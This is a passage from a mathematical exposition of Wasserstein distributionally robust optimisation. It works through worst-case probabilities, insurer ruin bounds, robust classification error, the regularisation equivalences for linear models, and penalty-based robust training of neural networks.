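which is the average of c_A(Z₀) with every value above u counted as zero. In other words, h(u) is the budget needed to move into A all the points that can reach it at a cost of at most u. If h is continuous, the slope of the dual objective at γ is ρ − h(1/γ), so the minimum is at the γ* for which

h(1/γ*) = ρ.

At that γ*, the dual objective equals

γ*ρ + P₀(c_A(Z₀) ≤ 1/γ*) − γ* h(1/γ*),

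and the outer terms cancel. This leaves

sup { P(A) : W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } = P₀(c_A(Z₀) ≤ 1/γ*).

The worst-case probability of A is thus the baseline probability of a larger event, the set of points whose cost of reaching A is at most 1/γ*. On the real line with distance as cost, the worst-case probability of exceeding a level a is the baseline probability of exceeding a − 1/γ*. A may have no nearest point, and a worst-case distribution may then not exist, so Blanchet and Murthy prove the formula with a sequence of nearly optimal plans. The calculation above avoids this difficulty because it uses only the dual.

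Blanchet's lecture slides *Optimal Transport Methods in Operations Research and Statistics* add the condition that ρ must not exceed the baseline average of c_A(Z₀). With a larger budget, the adversary can move all the probability mass into A, so the worst-case probability is 1 and γ* = 0. Within that limit, the threshold 1/γ* is the smallest u for which h(u) reaches ρ. When h has no formula, the threshold can be estimated by drawing samples from P₀, computing c_A for each, and adding the values from the smallest up until their total, divided by the sample size, reaches ρ.

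### Baselines with atoms

The function h jumps if P₀ puts positive probability on points that have the same cost of reaching A. This always happens with an empirical baseline, where every example has weight 1/n. The budget may then be large enough to move some of the probability at the threshold but not all of it.

Suppose five points have weight 0.2 each, their costs of reaching A are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the budget is 0.04. The first point is already in A. Moving the second costs 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02, which leaves 0.02 for the third. Moving all of the third would cost 0.04, so the adversary moves half of it. The worst-case probability is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The dual gives the same value, since at γ = 1/0.2 = 5 it equals 5 · 0.04 + 0.2 · (1 + 0.5) = 0.5. The enlarged event includes all of the third point, so its probability of 0.6 overstates the worst case.

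Blanchet and Murthy describe the general solution as a randomised plan. Write u for the threshold and h(u−) for the budget that the points strictly below it use up. Each point exactly at the threshold moves into A with probability

(ρ − h(u−)) / (h(u) − h(u−)),

as if an independent coin toss decided, and this spends the budget exactly. In a dataset where all the nonzero costs differ, the plan splits at most one example, so the enlarged-event formula is wrong by at most 1/n.

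### An insurer's probability of ruin

Blanchet and Murthy apply the formula to the standard model of an insurer's reserves, the Cramér-Lundberg model. The insurer starts with capital K. Claims X₁, X₂, … arrive at random times, on average one per unit of time, with mean m₁ and mean square m₂. Premiums come in at the rate (1 + η)m₁, where the *safety loading* η is the margin charged above the expected claims. The reserve at time t is

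R(t) = K + (1 + η) m₁ t − (sum of the claims up to time t),

and ruin means that it falls to zero or below before a fixed time T.

There is no simple way to compute this probability, even for such a plain model. A common substitute replaces the claims with a Brownian motion B that has the same mean and variance:

R_B(t) = K + η m₁ t − √m₂ B(t).

The probability that this process hits zero before T has a closed formula, but the formula uses only two moments of the claims, which give little information about how often a catastrophic claim arrives.

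The baseline P₀ is therefore the distribution of Brownian paths, and each "point" is an entire path. The transport cost is the square of the Skorokhod J₁ distance, under which two paths are close if a slight distortion of the time axis brings them to nearly the same height everywhere. If the insurer survives along a path, the change that causes ruin at the smallest transport cost is to shift the whole path down until its lowest point touches zero. That cost is the square of the lowest reserve, up to a constant that depends on the units. The enlarged event consists of all paths on which the reserve falls below some positive level s, which is the same as ruin for an insurer who began with K − s. So the worst-case ruin probability equals the ordinary Brownian ruin probability at this reduced initial capital, and the closed formula still applies.

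### Setting the budget by embedding

The bound protects the insurer only if the true claims process lies within the budget. W_c is the minimum average transport cost over all couplings, so the average cost under any coupling is an upper bound on it, as Blanchet's slides *Optimal Transport in Risk Analysis* point out. Finding a coupling whose average cost is within the budget is therefore enough to show that the condition holds.

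Blanchet and Murthy use a construction from a 1993 paper by Khoshnevisan that embeds the claims process in a Brownian motion. They simulate a Brownian path and register a claim each time it has dropped below its latest peak by the size of the next observed claim. A second path follows only the rising peak between claims and jumps down by the claim's size at each claim. Changing the clock then makes this path rise steadily between claims, as premium income does. The second path stays close to the Brownian path because it is built from it. They repeat this many times to estimate the average squared distance between the paths, with a confidence interval, and use the result to choose ρ. The procedure needs a sample of claims but no formula for their distribution.

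The confidence interval is the weak step because it relies on the central limit theorem, which requires the squared distance to have finite variance. In the numerical example, the probability that a claim exceeds x is x^(−2.2) for x above 1. A continuous path cannot match a jump, so the distance between the two paths grows at least in proportion to the largest claim. The squared distance therefore has a tail exponent of at most 1.1, which is enough for a finite mean but not for a finite variance. An average over simulated paths can easily miss the rare huge claims and so underestimate the budget.

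### The numbers

The example has T = 100, a safety loading of 0.1 and the claims just described. For these claims m₁ is about 1.83 and m₂ is 11, so under the Brownian model the insurer's gain over the whole period has a mean of about 18 and a standard deviation of about 33. Blanchet and Murthy compare the Brownian estimate and the worst-case bound with a large-deviation estimate, whose ratio to the true ruin probability tends to 1 as initial capital grows.

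| Initial capital | Reduced capital | Worst-case ruin probability | Brownian estimate ÷ large-deviation estimate | Worst case ÷ large-deviation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.23 | 0.2294 | 3.32 | 14.71 |
| 100 | 50.78 | 0.0488 | 0.107 | 12.28 |
| 150 | 62.76 | 0.0184 | 2.52 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.65 |
| 200 | 69.40 | 0.0102 | 5.35 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.80 |
| 250 | 74.29 | 0.0065 | 1.15 × 10⁻¹² | 10.98 |

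At a capital of 200, these figures imply a ruin probability of about 0.0009 by the large-deviation estimate and about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ by the Brownian one. The difference comes from single large claims. Roughly 100 claims arrive before T, and each exceeds 200 with probability 200^(−2.2), or about 0.0000087, so single claims alone give a ruin probability of almost 0.0009. The Brownian model has no jumps, so in it the insurer can lose 200 only through an accumulation of small losses.

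Blanchet and Murthy call the worst-case bound conservative but of the correct order of magnitude. This is a little generous, since the bound is 11 to 15 times the large-deviation estimate. Still, it is impressive that this ratio hardly changes while the Brownian estimate becomes useless. A rough calculation explains why. If the transport cost is squared distance, moving a fraction q of the paths to ruin from a large capital K has a total cost of about qK², so with a fixed budget the worst-case probability falls roughly like 1/K². The true probability falls like K^(−2.2), nearly the same rate. With plain distance as the cost, the bound would fall only like 1/K and become far too cautious for large K. With the cube of the distance, the average transport cost would be infinite and no budget would be large enough. The square was a good choice for these claims, but an insurer would need some knowledge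 of the tail to know that.

Under the robust bound, the insurer needs a capital of about 200 to hold the worst-case ruin probability to about 0.01. Blanchet and Murthy put the requirement under the Brownian model at 60, but from their table it appears to be about 70. The table's worst-case probabilities are Brownian ruin probabilities at the reduced capital, which are 0.0184 at 62.76 and 0.0102 at 69.40. Either way, the robust requirement is about three times as large. They note that insurers facing an uncertain model commonly multiply premiums or capital by a "hysteria factor" of 3 or 4, and they offer the robust bound as a principled replacement. In their calculations, raising premiums alone does not make the worst-case ruin probability arbitrarily small. The insurer must also start with enough capital, because a few large claims may arrive before the premiums have accumulated.

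The same approach works for a firm with two lines of business that may transfer a fraction β of a positive reserve from one to the other. Ruin occurs when the reserves (x₁, x₂) enter the region where βx₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 or x₁ + βx₂ ≤ 0. The worst case replaces both zeros by √((1 + β²)/γ*), so the region keeps its shape and its edges move outwards. (Blanchet and Murthy make the event closed by adding paths with jumps that come arbitrarily close to the region without entering it.) If the modeller trusts the model of one line less than the other, the transport cost can be set lower for changes to that line, and the region then grows more in that direction.

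### Why relative entropy does not work here

Relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is infinite if the other distribution gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under the baseline. Brownian motion, the baseline here, has paths that are jagged everywhere, so the probability that a path contains a straight stretch is zero. Under the claims process that probability is one, because the reserve rises in a straight line between claims. A relative-entropy ball around Brownian motion therefore excludes the claims process, and the worst case over the ball gives no guarantee about an insurer whose reserves jump.

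Replacing Brownian motion with a more elaborate continuous process does not solve the problem. Blanchet and Murthy note that if the baseline is a diffusion (a continuous process driven by Brownian noise), the ball contains only diffusions with the same volatility. The modeller therefore cannot test the effect of even a small error in the volatility.

### Misclassification as the event

For a classifier, let A be the set of pairs (x, y) for which the correct label y does not get strictly the highest score. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. It counts ties as errors, which makes A closed if the scores are continuous in x. If the transport cost forbids changing labels, c_A(x₀, y₀) is the cost of moving x₀ to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong when the true label is y₀. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification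 via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, call this the distance to misclassification and apply the same dual to it.

Suppose a classifier already gets 10% of inputs wrong. The other 90% lie at distances from the error region that are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the cost equals distance. Moving every input within distance u into the error region costs

h(u) = ∫ from 0 to u of 0.9 s ds = 0.45 u².

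Inputs that are already misclassified use none of the budget, so the atom at distance zero causes no problem. A budget of 0.0045 gives u² = 0.01, so u = 0.1 and γ* = 10. The worst-case error is the probability that an input lies within 0.1 of the error region, which is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19.

We can check this with the dual. At γ = 10 the budget term is 10 · 0.0045 = 0.045. The inputs that are already wrong contribute 0.1, and the others contribute

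0.9 · ∫ from 0 to 0.1 of (1 − 10s) ds = 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.045.

For any γ ≥ 1, the dual objective is 0.0045γ + 0.1 + 0.45/γ. Its minimum is again 0.19, at γ = 10. At γ = 5 or γ = 20, it gives the looser bound 0.2125.

An average movement of 0.0045 almost doubles the error rate, even though distances to the boundary are as large as 1. The adversary achieves this by moving only the 9% of inputs nearest the boundary, by 0.05 on average. If it chose correctly classified inputs at random, each would have to move by 0.5 on average and the error would reach only 10.9%. If it moved every input by 0.0045, the most a pointwise adversary with that radius can do, the error would be about 10.4%.

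For budgets up to 0.45, the worst-case error is 0.1 + 0.9√(ρ/0.45), so four times the budget only doubles the added error.

| Budget ρ | Threshold 1/γ* | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0045 | 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.018 | 0.2 | 28% |
| 0.1125 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.45 | 1 | 100% |

### Finite datasets and the choice of classifier

For a finite dataset, Ho-Nguyen and Wright identify the adversary's problem as a *fractional knapsack problem*, which is to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load when items can be cut into pieces. Each example is an item. Every unit of probability has the same value, and its weight is its distance to misclassification. The best strategy is to take the lightest items first and cut the last one to fit, as in the five-point example.

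While the budget ρ is too small to move even one correctly classified example completely, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus ρ/d, where d is the smallest distance among the correctly classified examples. With 1,000 equally weighted examples and d = 0.05, this holds for budgets up to 0.00005, and a budget of that size adds one example in a thousand to the error. For small enough budgets, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the most robust classifier is the one with the fewest errors on the data and, among those, the one with the largest d. This extends the classical maximum-margin classifier to data that no available classifier can separate perfectly.

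With a larger budget, the worst-case error depends on more than one example. To push the error rate up to α, the adversary must move the fraction α of inputs with the smallest distances, which uses α times their average distance, counting inputs that are already wrong as distance zero. The worst-case error stays below α exactly when this amount exceeds ρ. In the uniform example, the nearest 19% of inputs have an average distance of about 0.0237, so moving them uses the whole budget of 0.0045 (0.19 · 0.0237). A classifier that minimises the worst-case error therefore makes the average distance of its most vulnerable inputs as large as possible. Ho-Nguyen and Wright express this in financial terms as optimising the *conditional value-at-risk* of the distance, which is its average over the worst cases.

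Le and colleagues observe that dividing up the budget is easy once the distances are known, but that finding them exactly can be hard for nonlinear classifiers such as neural networks, for which an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. For linear classifiers, the error region is a half-space and the distance has a formula. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015) had already derived the worst-case misclassification probability of such a classifier over a Wasserstein ball around the training data. If the ball is large enough to contain the true distribution with a given confidence, this probability is an upper bound on the true error rate with at least that confidence.

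## Linear models, regularisation and the pointwise adversary

For linear classifiers, the dual problem has an exact solution for common training losses and for the error rate. For those training losses, the worst-case expected loss equals the average loss on the data plus the budget times a norm of the weights. Statisticians had long added penalties of this kind to the loss to reduce overfitting, a practice called *regularisation*.

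### Logistic loss with fixed labels

Write the two labels as y = −1 and y = +1, and let the classifier predict the sign of the score ⟨θ, x⟩, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by θ. The *margin* m = y⟨θ, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is correct. Logistic regression uses the loss

ℓ(θ; (x, y)) = log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩)),

which is the cross-entropy of a model with two labels. The transport cost again forbids changing labels, and altering the input costs the distance ‖x − x₀‖ in some norm.

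The *dual norm* of the weights,

‖θ‖_* = max { ⟨θ, u⟩ : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 },

is the most that the score can change when the input moves by one unit. It depends on how one measures distance between inputs. For θ = (3, −4) it is 5 if distance is Euclidean, 7 if distance means the largest change in any coordinate, and 4 if distance means the sum of the changes.

To find the robust surrogate φ_γ, consider an adversary who moves an input by a distance t. The margin falls by at most t‖θ‖_*. The slope of log(1 + e^(−m)) lies between −1 and 0, so the loss rises by at most t‖θ‖_*, while the adversary pays γt. If γ ≥ ‖θ‖_*, no move is worth its price, and φ_γ equals the ordinary loss. If γ < ‖θ‖_*, the adversary can push the input in the most damaging direction. Since log(1 + e^(−m)) is never less than −m, an input with initial margin m₀ then gives a loss, net of transport charges, of at least

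t(‖θ‖_* − γ) − m₀.

This grows without limit as t increases, so φ_γ is infinite. The dual problem therefore rules out every γ below ‖θ‖_*, and above that value its objective only rises with γ. The minimum is at γ* = ‖θ‖_*, which gives

sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ) + ρ‖θ‖_*.

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* obtained this formula in 2015 by writing the loss as the upper envelope of a family of linear functions. (Its lemma prints minus infinity for the case γ < ‖θ‖_*, but this is a misprint, and the proof arrives at plus infinity.)

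### What the adversary does with unlimited room

No distribution attains this worst case. Suppose all the baseline probability is at a single point with margin 2, ‖θ‖_* = 5, and the budget is 0.1. Each row below uses exactly that budget.

| Fraction of the probability moved | Distance moved | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.127 |
| all | 0.1 | 0.201 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 0.419 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 0.606 |
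| 1/1,000 | 100 | 0.625 |
| limit | | 0.627 |

The adversary gains by moving a smaller amount of probability a greater distance, because the loss is steepest far on the wrong side of the boundary. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, construct nearly worst-case distributions of this kind for any dataset. When labels are fixed, their construction moves only a vanishing share of one example's probability, sending it to infinity.

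The exact formula thus depends on inputs being able to move any distance. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so φ_γ is finite for every γ, and by weak duality the formula gives only an upper bound. If the point in the example could move at most 1, the worst case would be the row with loss 0.419, and the bound of 0.627 would be about 50% too high. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe the logistic problem on a bounded set as intractable in general, though a decomposition algorithm by Luo and Mehrotra can handle it. A piecewise linear loss is easier because the problem remains a finite convex programme when the inputs are bounded.

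### Labels that may be wrong

The formula also assumes that every recorded label is correct, which *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* considers untenable in most applications. It therefore lets the adversary flip a label at a finite cost κ. Flipping the label of an example with margin m raises its logistic loss by exactly m, so the worst-case loss becomes

min over γ ≥ ‖θ‖_* of { γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, mᵢ − γκ) }.

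The additional term penalises very confident predictions, since these would be the most costly if the label were wrong. It vanishes as κ grows.

The 2015 paper compared κ = 1 with ordinary and regularised logistic regression on three medical and radar datasets and three pairs of MNIST digits, averaging over 100 random splits or samples. On the digits 5 and 6, accuracy was 94.9% for ordinary logistic regression, 95.7% with regularisation and 96.7% with κ = 1. Across all six tasks, κ = 1 was between 0.3 and 1 percentage points more accurate than regularised regression, often less than the standard deviation between trials. The gain was clearer in the average loss over the worst cases, which was 4% to 43% lower than with regularised regression. Computation took longer, at 9.2 seconds against 4.2 for 1,000 examples with a general-purpose solver. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein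 Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) developed a specialised algorithm for this problem.

### The pointwise adversary's logistic loss

A pointwise adversary with radius ε lowers each margin by ε‖θ‖_* and can do no more. The logistic loss decreases as the margin grows, so the largest loss at (x, y) is

log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩ + ε‖θ‖_*)).

The pointwise formula has the same norm as the distributional one, but inside the logarithm, so its effect depends on each example's margin. With ‖θ‖_* = 5 and ε = 0.1, the attack raises the loss by 0.48 at margin −3, by 0.07 at margin 2 and by less than 0.002 at margin 6. The distributional adversary with ρ = 0.1 adds 0.5 to the average loss whatever the margins are.

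This difference affects training, for example when some θ classifies every training example correctly and leaves each of them further than ε from the decision boundary. Scaling up θ then drives the pointwise loss towards zero without moving the boundary, so no finite θ minimises that loss. With the norm penalty, the optimal θ is always finite because the penalty grows with the weights.

With a large enough radius, both adversaries make θ = 0 the best choice, which gives a classifier that ignores its input. The thresholds follow from the slope of the logistic loss at zero margin, which is −½. Let a be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the data. The distributional adversary forces θ = 0 once ρ reaches ½‖a‖, and the pointwise adversary does so once ε reaches ‖a‖. The pointwise threshold is twice as large because its penalty is inside the logarithm, where the slope halves the penalty's effect.

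*Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) combines the distributional and pointwise adversaries in a single model. It narrows the ambiguity set to distributions that lie close to two datasets at once.

### Other losses

The argument for the logistic loss used only its steepest slope and the fact that the loss approaches that slope far from the boundary. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for any convex loss of the margin whose slope never exceeds a constant K in size, provided that inputs are unbounded and labels fixed:

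worst-case loss = average loss + ρK‖θ‖_*,

where K is the smallest such constant. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) has K = 1 and gives a version of the support vector machine. The standard version penalises ‖θ‖² instead of ‖θ‖, and no ambiguity set of this type produces a squared penalty. The two versions nevertheless have the same solutions, in the sense that for every weight on one penalty there is a weight on the other that leads to the same classifier.

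Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, do not require the loss to be convex. Instead, they require its slope to approach its largest value at infinity. As printed, the condition must hold in both directions, which excludes the hinge and logistic losses, but their proof works if it holds in one. A bounded loss fails the condition in both directions because it flattens out far from the boundary. The formula still gives an upper bound in that case, but for large budgets the bound can exceed the highest value the loss can take.

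An adversary who may move each example only as a whole, by an average distance of at most ρ, has nearly the same power. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the two worst-case losses are equal if, for every θ, some training example lies where the loss is steepest. For the hinge loss, this means that no linear classifier separates the data with all margins at least 1. The logistic loss never reaches its steepest slope, so it does not meet this condition, but the two worst-case losses are still close in large datasets because the adversary can use the whole distance budget on one example. A short calculation shows that they differ by at most log(1 + e^m)/n, where n is the number of examples and m is the smallest margin in the data. With 1,000 examples and m = 2, this is about 0.002.

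With plain distance as the cost, the worst case for squared error is infinite, as in the earlier example with the loss z². Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, use squared distance. In linear regression the label y is a number, and the residual is e = y − ⟨θ, x⟩. Moving x by t can raise |e| to |e| + t‖θ‖_*, so φ_γ is the largest value of

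(|e| + t‖θ‖_*)² − γt².

This is infinite if γ < ‖θ‖_*², and equals e²γ/(γ − ‖θ‖_*²) if γ > ‖θ‖_*². Let A be the root mean square residual on the data. Minimising the dual objective over γ gives

worst-case squared error = (A + √ρ ‖θ‖_*)².

If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, ‖θ‖_* is the sum of the absolute weights. Minimising the expression in brackets is then the *square-root lasso*, a standard method for regression with many inputs that tends to set most of the weights to zero. The regularisation weight is √ρ, so choosing the budget ρ also sets this weight. Blanchet and colleagues developed a statistical argument for choosing the budget. A worst-case distribution does exist here, and it moves each example by |e|√ρ/A, a distance proportional to the size of its residual e.

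The connection between robustness and regularisation was known before transport-based ambiguity sets were introduced. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues credit El Ghaoui and Lebret with discovering it for least squares, where the adversary perturbs the data matrix directly.

### Infinite order and the strength of the two adversaries

The pointwise adversary also corresponds to a Wasserstein ball. As p grows, the p-Wasserstein distance gives more weight to the longest moves. Its limit is the *∞-Wasserstein distance*, the smallest r (strictly, the infimum) for which some transport plan moves no probability further than r. A ball of radius r in this distance allows an adversary to move every input by up to r. The worst case over such a ball around a sample is therefore the objective of adversarial training, as Gao and colleagues state. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional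 robustness of neural networks*, credit Staib and Jegelka with recognising in 2017 that adversarial training is a case of Wasserstein DRO.

If a transport plan moves no mass further than r, the average p-th power of the distance is at most r^p. The p-Wasserstein ball of radius r therefore contains the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius r, so a distributional adversary is at least as strong as a pointwise adversary with the same radius. By the same reasoning, lowering p at the same radius never weakens the adversary. An upper bound on the loss for a finite p therefore also holds against the pointwise attack, but the converse need not hold. These comparisons require equal radii rather than equal budgets, because the budget is ρ = r^p. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to a budget of 0.1 for p = 1 but 0.01 for p = 2.

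In the earlier example with uniformly spread distances to the error region, a radius of 0.0045 gives an error rate of about 10.4% for the pointwise adversary, 13.7% for order 2 and 19% for order 1. Bai and colleagues describe a finite-order attacker as strictly stronger than a pointwise one, because it can divide its budget unevenly between images. One exception is the absolute residual loss |y − ⟨θ, x⟩| with fixed labels, where the adversary can add t‖θ‖_* to any example's loss by moving it a distance t. It therefore gains nothing by redistributing its moves, and the worst-case loss is the average loss plus r‖θ‖_* for every order.

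### The gradient norm as an approximation

For losses without an exact formula, one can approximate the worst case for a small radius. To first order, moving an example by tᵢ in the most damaging direction raises its loss by tᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The adversary therefore maximises the average of tᵢgᵢ, subject to the average of tᵢ^p being at most r^p. Hölder's inequality gives the answer. Writing V(r) for the worst-case loss over a p-Wasserstein ball of radius r,

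V(r) ≈ E_P₀[ℓ(θ; Z)] + r · (E_P₀[‖∇ₓℓ(θ; Z)‖_*^q])^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the pointwise adversary, q = 1, so the added term is r times the average gradient norm, and every input with a nonzero gradient moves by r. If distance is measured as the largest change in any pixel, this move is the one used in the fast gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues. For p = 2, the added term contains the root mean square of the gradient norms, and each input moves in proportion to its own gradient norm.

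Bai and colleagues state the expansion for p > 1 and for losses that change by at most a constant times the distance moved. The approximation error then becomes negligible relative to r as r shrinks. Gao and colleagues call robust training "asymptotically equivalent" to adding the gradient term as a penalty, and suggest this penalty as a practical way to regularise large non-convex models.

The expansion is exact at every radius for the absolute residual, because that loss rises at a constant rate in the damaging direction. For squared error with p = 2, it omits exactly r²‖θ‖_*². For the logistic loss, it is approximate. In the example with margin 2 and ‖θ‖_* = 5, the gradient norm is 0.596. At r = 0.1, the expansion gives a loss increase of 0.060 under the pointwise attack, but the actual increase is 0.074. At r = 0.01, the estimate is about 2% too low.

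The expansion fails for order 1. At r = 0.1 it would again predict a rise of about 0.060, but the true rise is 0.5 because the adversary exploits the steep part of the loss far from the data. The expansion also fails for the error rate, whose gradient is zero at almost every input even though a small budget can move many inputs across the boundary.

If the loss is convex in the input, as all the training losses above are, it never lies below its tangent, so the expansion can understate the worst case but not overstate it. For a neural network, it can do either. A small average gradient norm is therefore encouraging, but it does not bound the worst-case loss.

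### Linear regression between the two adversaries

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study squared error for every order from 2 to infinity. (Below 2 the worst case is infinite.) They fix the labels and prove that the worst-case loss equals

max of (1/n) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + tᵢ‖θ‖_*)², over tᵢ ≥ 0 with (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ^p ≤ r^p.

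This is adversarial training in which each example has its own radius tᵢ and the examples share a total allowance. At p = 2 it reduces to the square-root lasso, and at p = ∞ every tᵢ equals r. When the squares are expanded, both objectives contain the mean squared residual and r²‖θ‖_*². They differ only in the remaining term, which is 2r‖θ‖_* times the root mean square residual for p = 2 and times the mean absolute residual for p = ∞. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute residual is about 0.8 times the root mean square, so this term is about a fifth smaller for p = ∞.

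Their statistical results are correspondingly similar across orders. Suppose that the labels come from a true linear rule plus normally distributed noise. The error is the average squared difference between the fitted and true predictions on the training inputs. With a suitable radius, it falls at least as fast as 1/√n for every p, and as fast as 1/n if few of the true weights are nonzero and the inputs are not too strongly correlated. The radius can be set without knowing the noise level, as was already known for the square-root lasso and adversarial training. In simulations, the error followed the predicted rates for p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞. Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether the choice of p matters much for some problems. Their experiments could not show a difference in resistance to attack, since they measured the error on unaltered inputs.

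The choice of p does matter when there are more weights than examples, so that many choices of θ fit the training data perfectly. For small enough r, the robust solution is the perfect fit with the smallest ‖θ‖_*. Stefansson and colleagues show that this holds up to a radius that is the same for all p > 2, including infinity, and typically larger for p = 2. The square-root lasso may therefore still reproduce every noisy label at a radius where adversarial training no longer does, even though the square-root lasso guards against the stronger adversary. The expanded squares suggest that this is because leaving a residual e on one example out of n raises the mean absolute residual by |e|/n but the root mean square residual by |e|/√n, so giving up a perfect fit increases the objective more under the square-root lasso.

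## Training a neural classifier with a penalty instead of a budget

The exact formulas for linear models depend on the loss being a simple function of one score. A deep network has no such structure, so its robust surrogate φ_γ has no formula, and one has to search numerically for the worst input. If the budget ρ is fixed in advance, training means solving

minimise over θ and γ ≥ 0: γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ; zᵢ).

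The best γ depends on both ρ and θ, and it may be small. The adversary can then afford long moves, and a search over distant inputs may meet many local maxima. If it stops at one of the lower ones, it underestimates φ_γ, and the computed value is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Sinha and colleagues regard the problem as intractable for deep networks when ρ is arbitrary. They therefore drop ρ, fix γ, and minimise

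F(θ) = E_P₀[φ_γ(θ; Z)] = sup over P of { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] − γ W_c(P, P₀) },

where P₀ is the empirical distribution of the training data. This is the *penalty problem*. The adversary may choose any distribution but pays γ per unit of transport cost.

The adversary's transport cost then depends on θ and is known only after training, as the *achieved budget* ρ̂. If θ* and γ* solve the problem with budget ρ, then θ* also minimises F at the penalty γ*. If the loss is convex in θ, the converse also holds, and every γ corresponds to some budget. For a neural network, the best parameters for a given γ may not be optimal for any budget.

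### When the inner search is easy

The inner search maximises f(z) = ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) over z. Sinha and colleagues noticed that subtracting a large enough multiple of the cost makes f concave even if the loss is not. They need two assumptions. The first is that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is L-Lipschitz, so that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. A Taylor expansion then gives

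ℓ(θ; z′) ≤ ℓ(θ; z) + ⟨∇_z ℓ(θ; z), z′ − z⟩ + (L/2)‖z′ − z‖².

The second is that the cost is *1-strongly convex* in the destination, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as half the squared distance:

c(z′, z₀) ≥ c(z, z₀) + ⟨∇_z c(z, z₀), z′ − z⟩ + ½‖z′ − z‖².

Multiplying the inequality for the cost by γ and subtracting it from the one for the loss gives

f(z′) ≤ f(z) + ⟨∇f(z), z′ − z⟩ − ½(γ − L)‖z′ − z‖².

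If γ > L, the graph of f therefore falls below each of its tangent planes by an amount that grows with the square of the distance. This makes f *strongly concave* with constant γ − L. It has a single maximiser and no other local maxima, so gradient ascent with a suitable step size converges to that maximiser. At γ = L the quadratic term vanishes and f is only concave.

Gradient ascent on a strongly concave function also converges quickly. If the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance and the step size is 1/(γ + L), each step multiplies the distance to the maximiser by at most 2L/(γ + L). This factor is 2/3 for γ = 2L and about 0.95 for γ = 1.1L. Sinha and colleagues take 15 ascent steps in their experiments. By this bound, 15 steps reduce the distance to at most about 0.2% of its initial value for γ = 2L and about 48% for γ = 1.1L.

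The threshold for γ depends on the scale of the cost. Half the squared Euclidean distance is 1-strongly convex, but the experiments use the squared distance itself, which is 2-strongly convex. The inner problem is then strongly concave when 2γ > L, with constant 2γ − L, so the condition γ > L is sufficient but twice as strict as necessary. A penalty of 3 on the squared distance is the same as a penalty of 6 on half of it, so values of γ from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same cost.

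### A quadratic example

Take the loss ℓ(z) = z²/2, the cost c(z, z₀) = (z − z₀)²/2 and the starting point z₀ = 1. The slope of the loss is z, so L = 1. The adversary maximises

z²/2 − γ(z − 1)²/2.

The slope of this expression is z − γ(z − 1), which is zero at z = γ/(γ − 1). Substituting this value gives

φ_γ(1) = γ/(2(γ − 1)).

| γ | Worst-case point z | Loss at z | Transport cost | φ_γ(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
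| 10 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.006 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 60.5 | 50 | 5.5 |

The loss at z₀ is 0.5. As γ approaches 1 from above, small reductions in the penalty greatly increase the distance moved.

At γ = 1 the squared terms cancel and leave z − ½, which has no maximum, so φ_γ(1) is infinite. For γ below 1 the loss grows faster than the penalised cost, so the point γ/(γ − 1) is the minimum of the expression. With γ = 0.5, for example, the minimum is −0.5, at z = −1.

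Real inputs such as pixel values have limits, which keep φ_γ finite, but the search can still miss the highest point. Suppose z must lie between −4 and 4 and γ = 0.5. The expression now has a local maximum at each end of the interval, with value 5.75 at z = 4 and 1.75 at z = −4. Gradient ascent from z₀ = 1 climbs towards 4, but a search that began below −1 would end at the lower maximum at −4. With thousands of pixels there may be many local maxima, and the one nearest the original image may not be the highest.

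### How much robustness a large penalty allows

Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for "small to moderate" robustness. The logistic loss illustrates what this means. Its second derivative with respect to the margin is at most ¼, so L = ‖θ‖²/4 if distance is Euclidean. If the cost is half the squared distance, the adversary benefits from moving an input across the decision boundary only when the input's margin is below ‖θ‖²/(2γ). When γ > L, this threshold is less than 2. A margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for the correct label, so the adversary can overturn only predictions that give the correct label a lower probability than that.

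For example, if ‖θ‖ = 5, then L = 6.25, and an input with margin 2 lies 0.4 from the decision boundary. At γ = 12.5, the adversary moves that input by only about 0.06.

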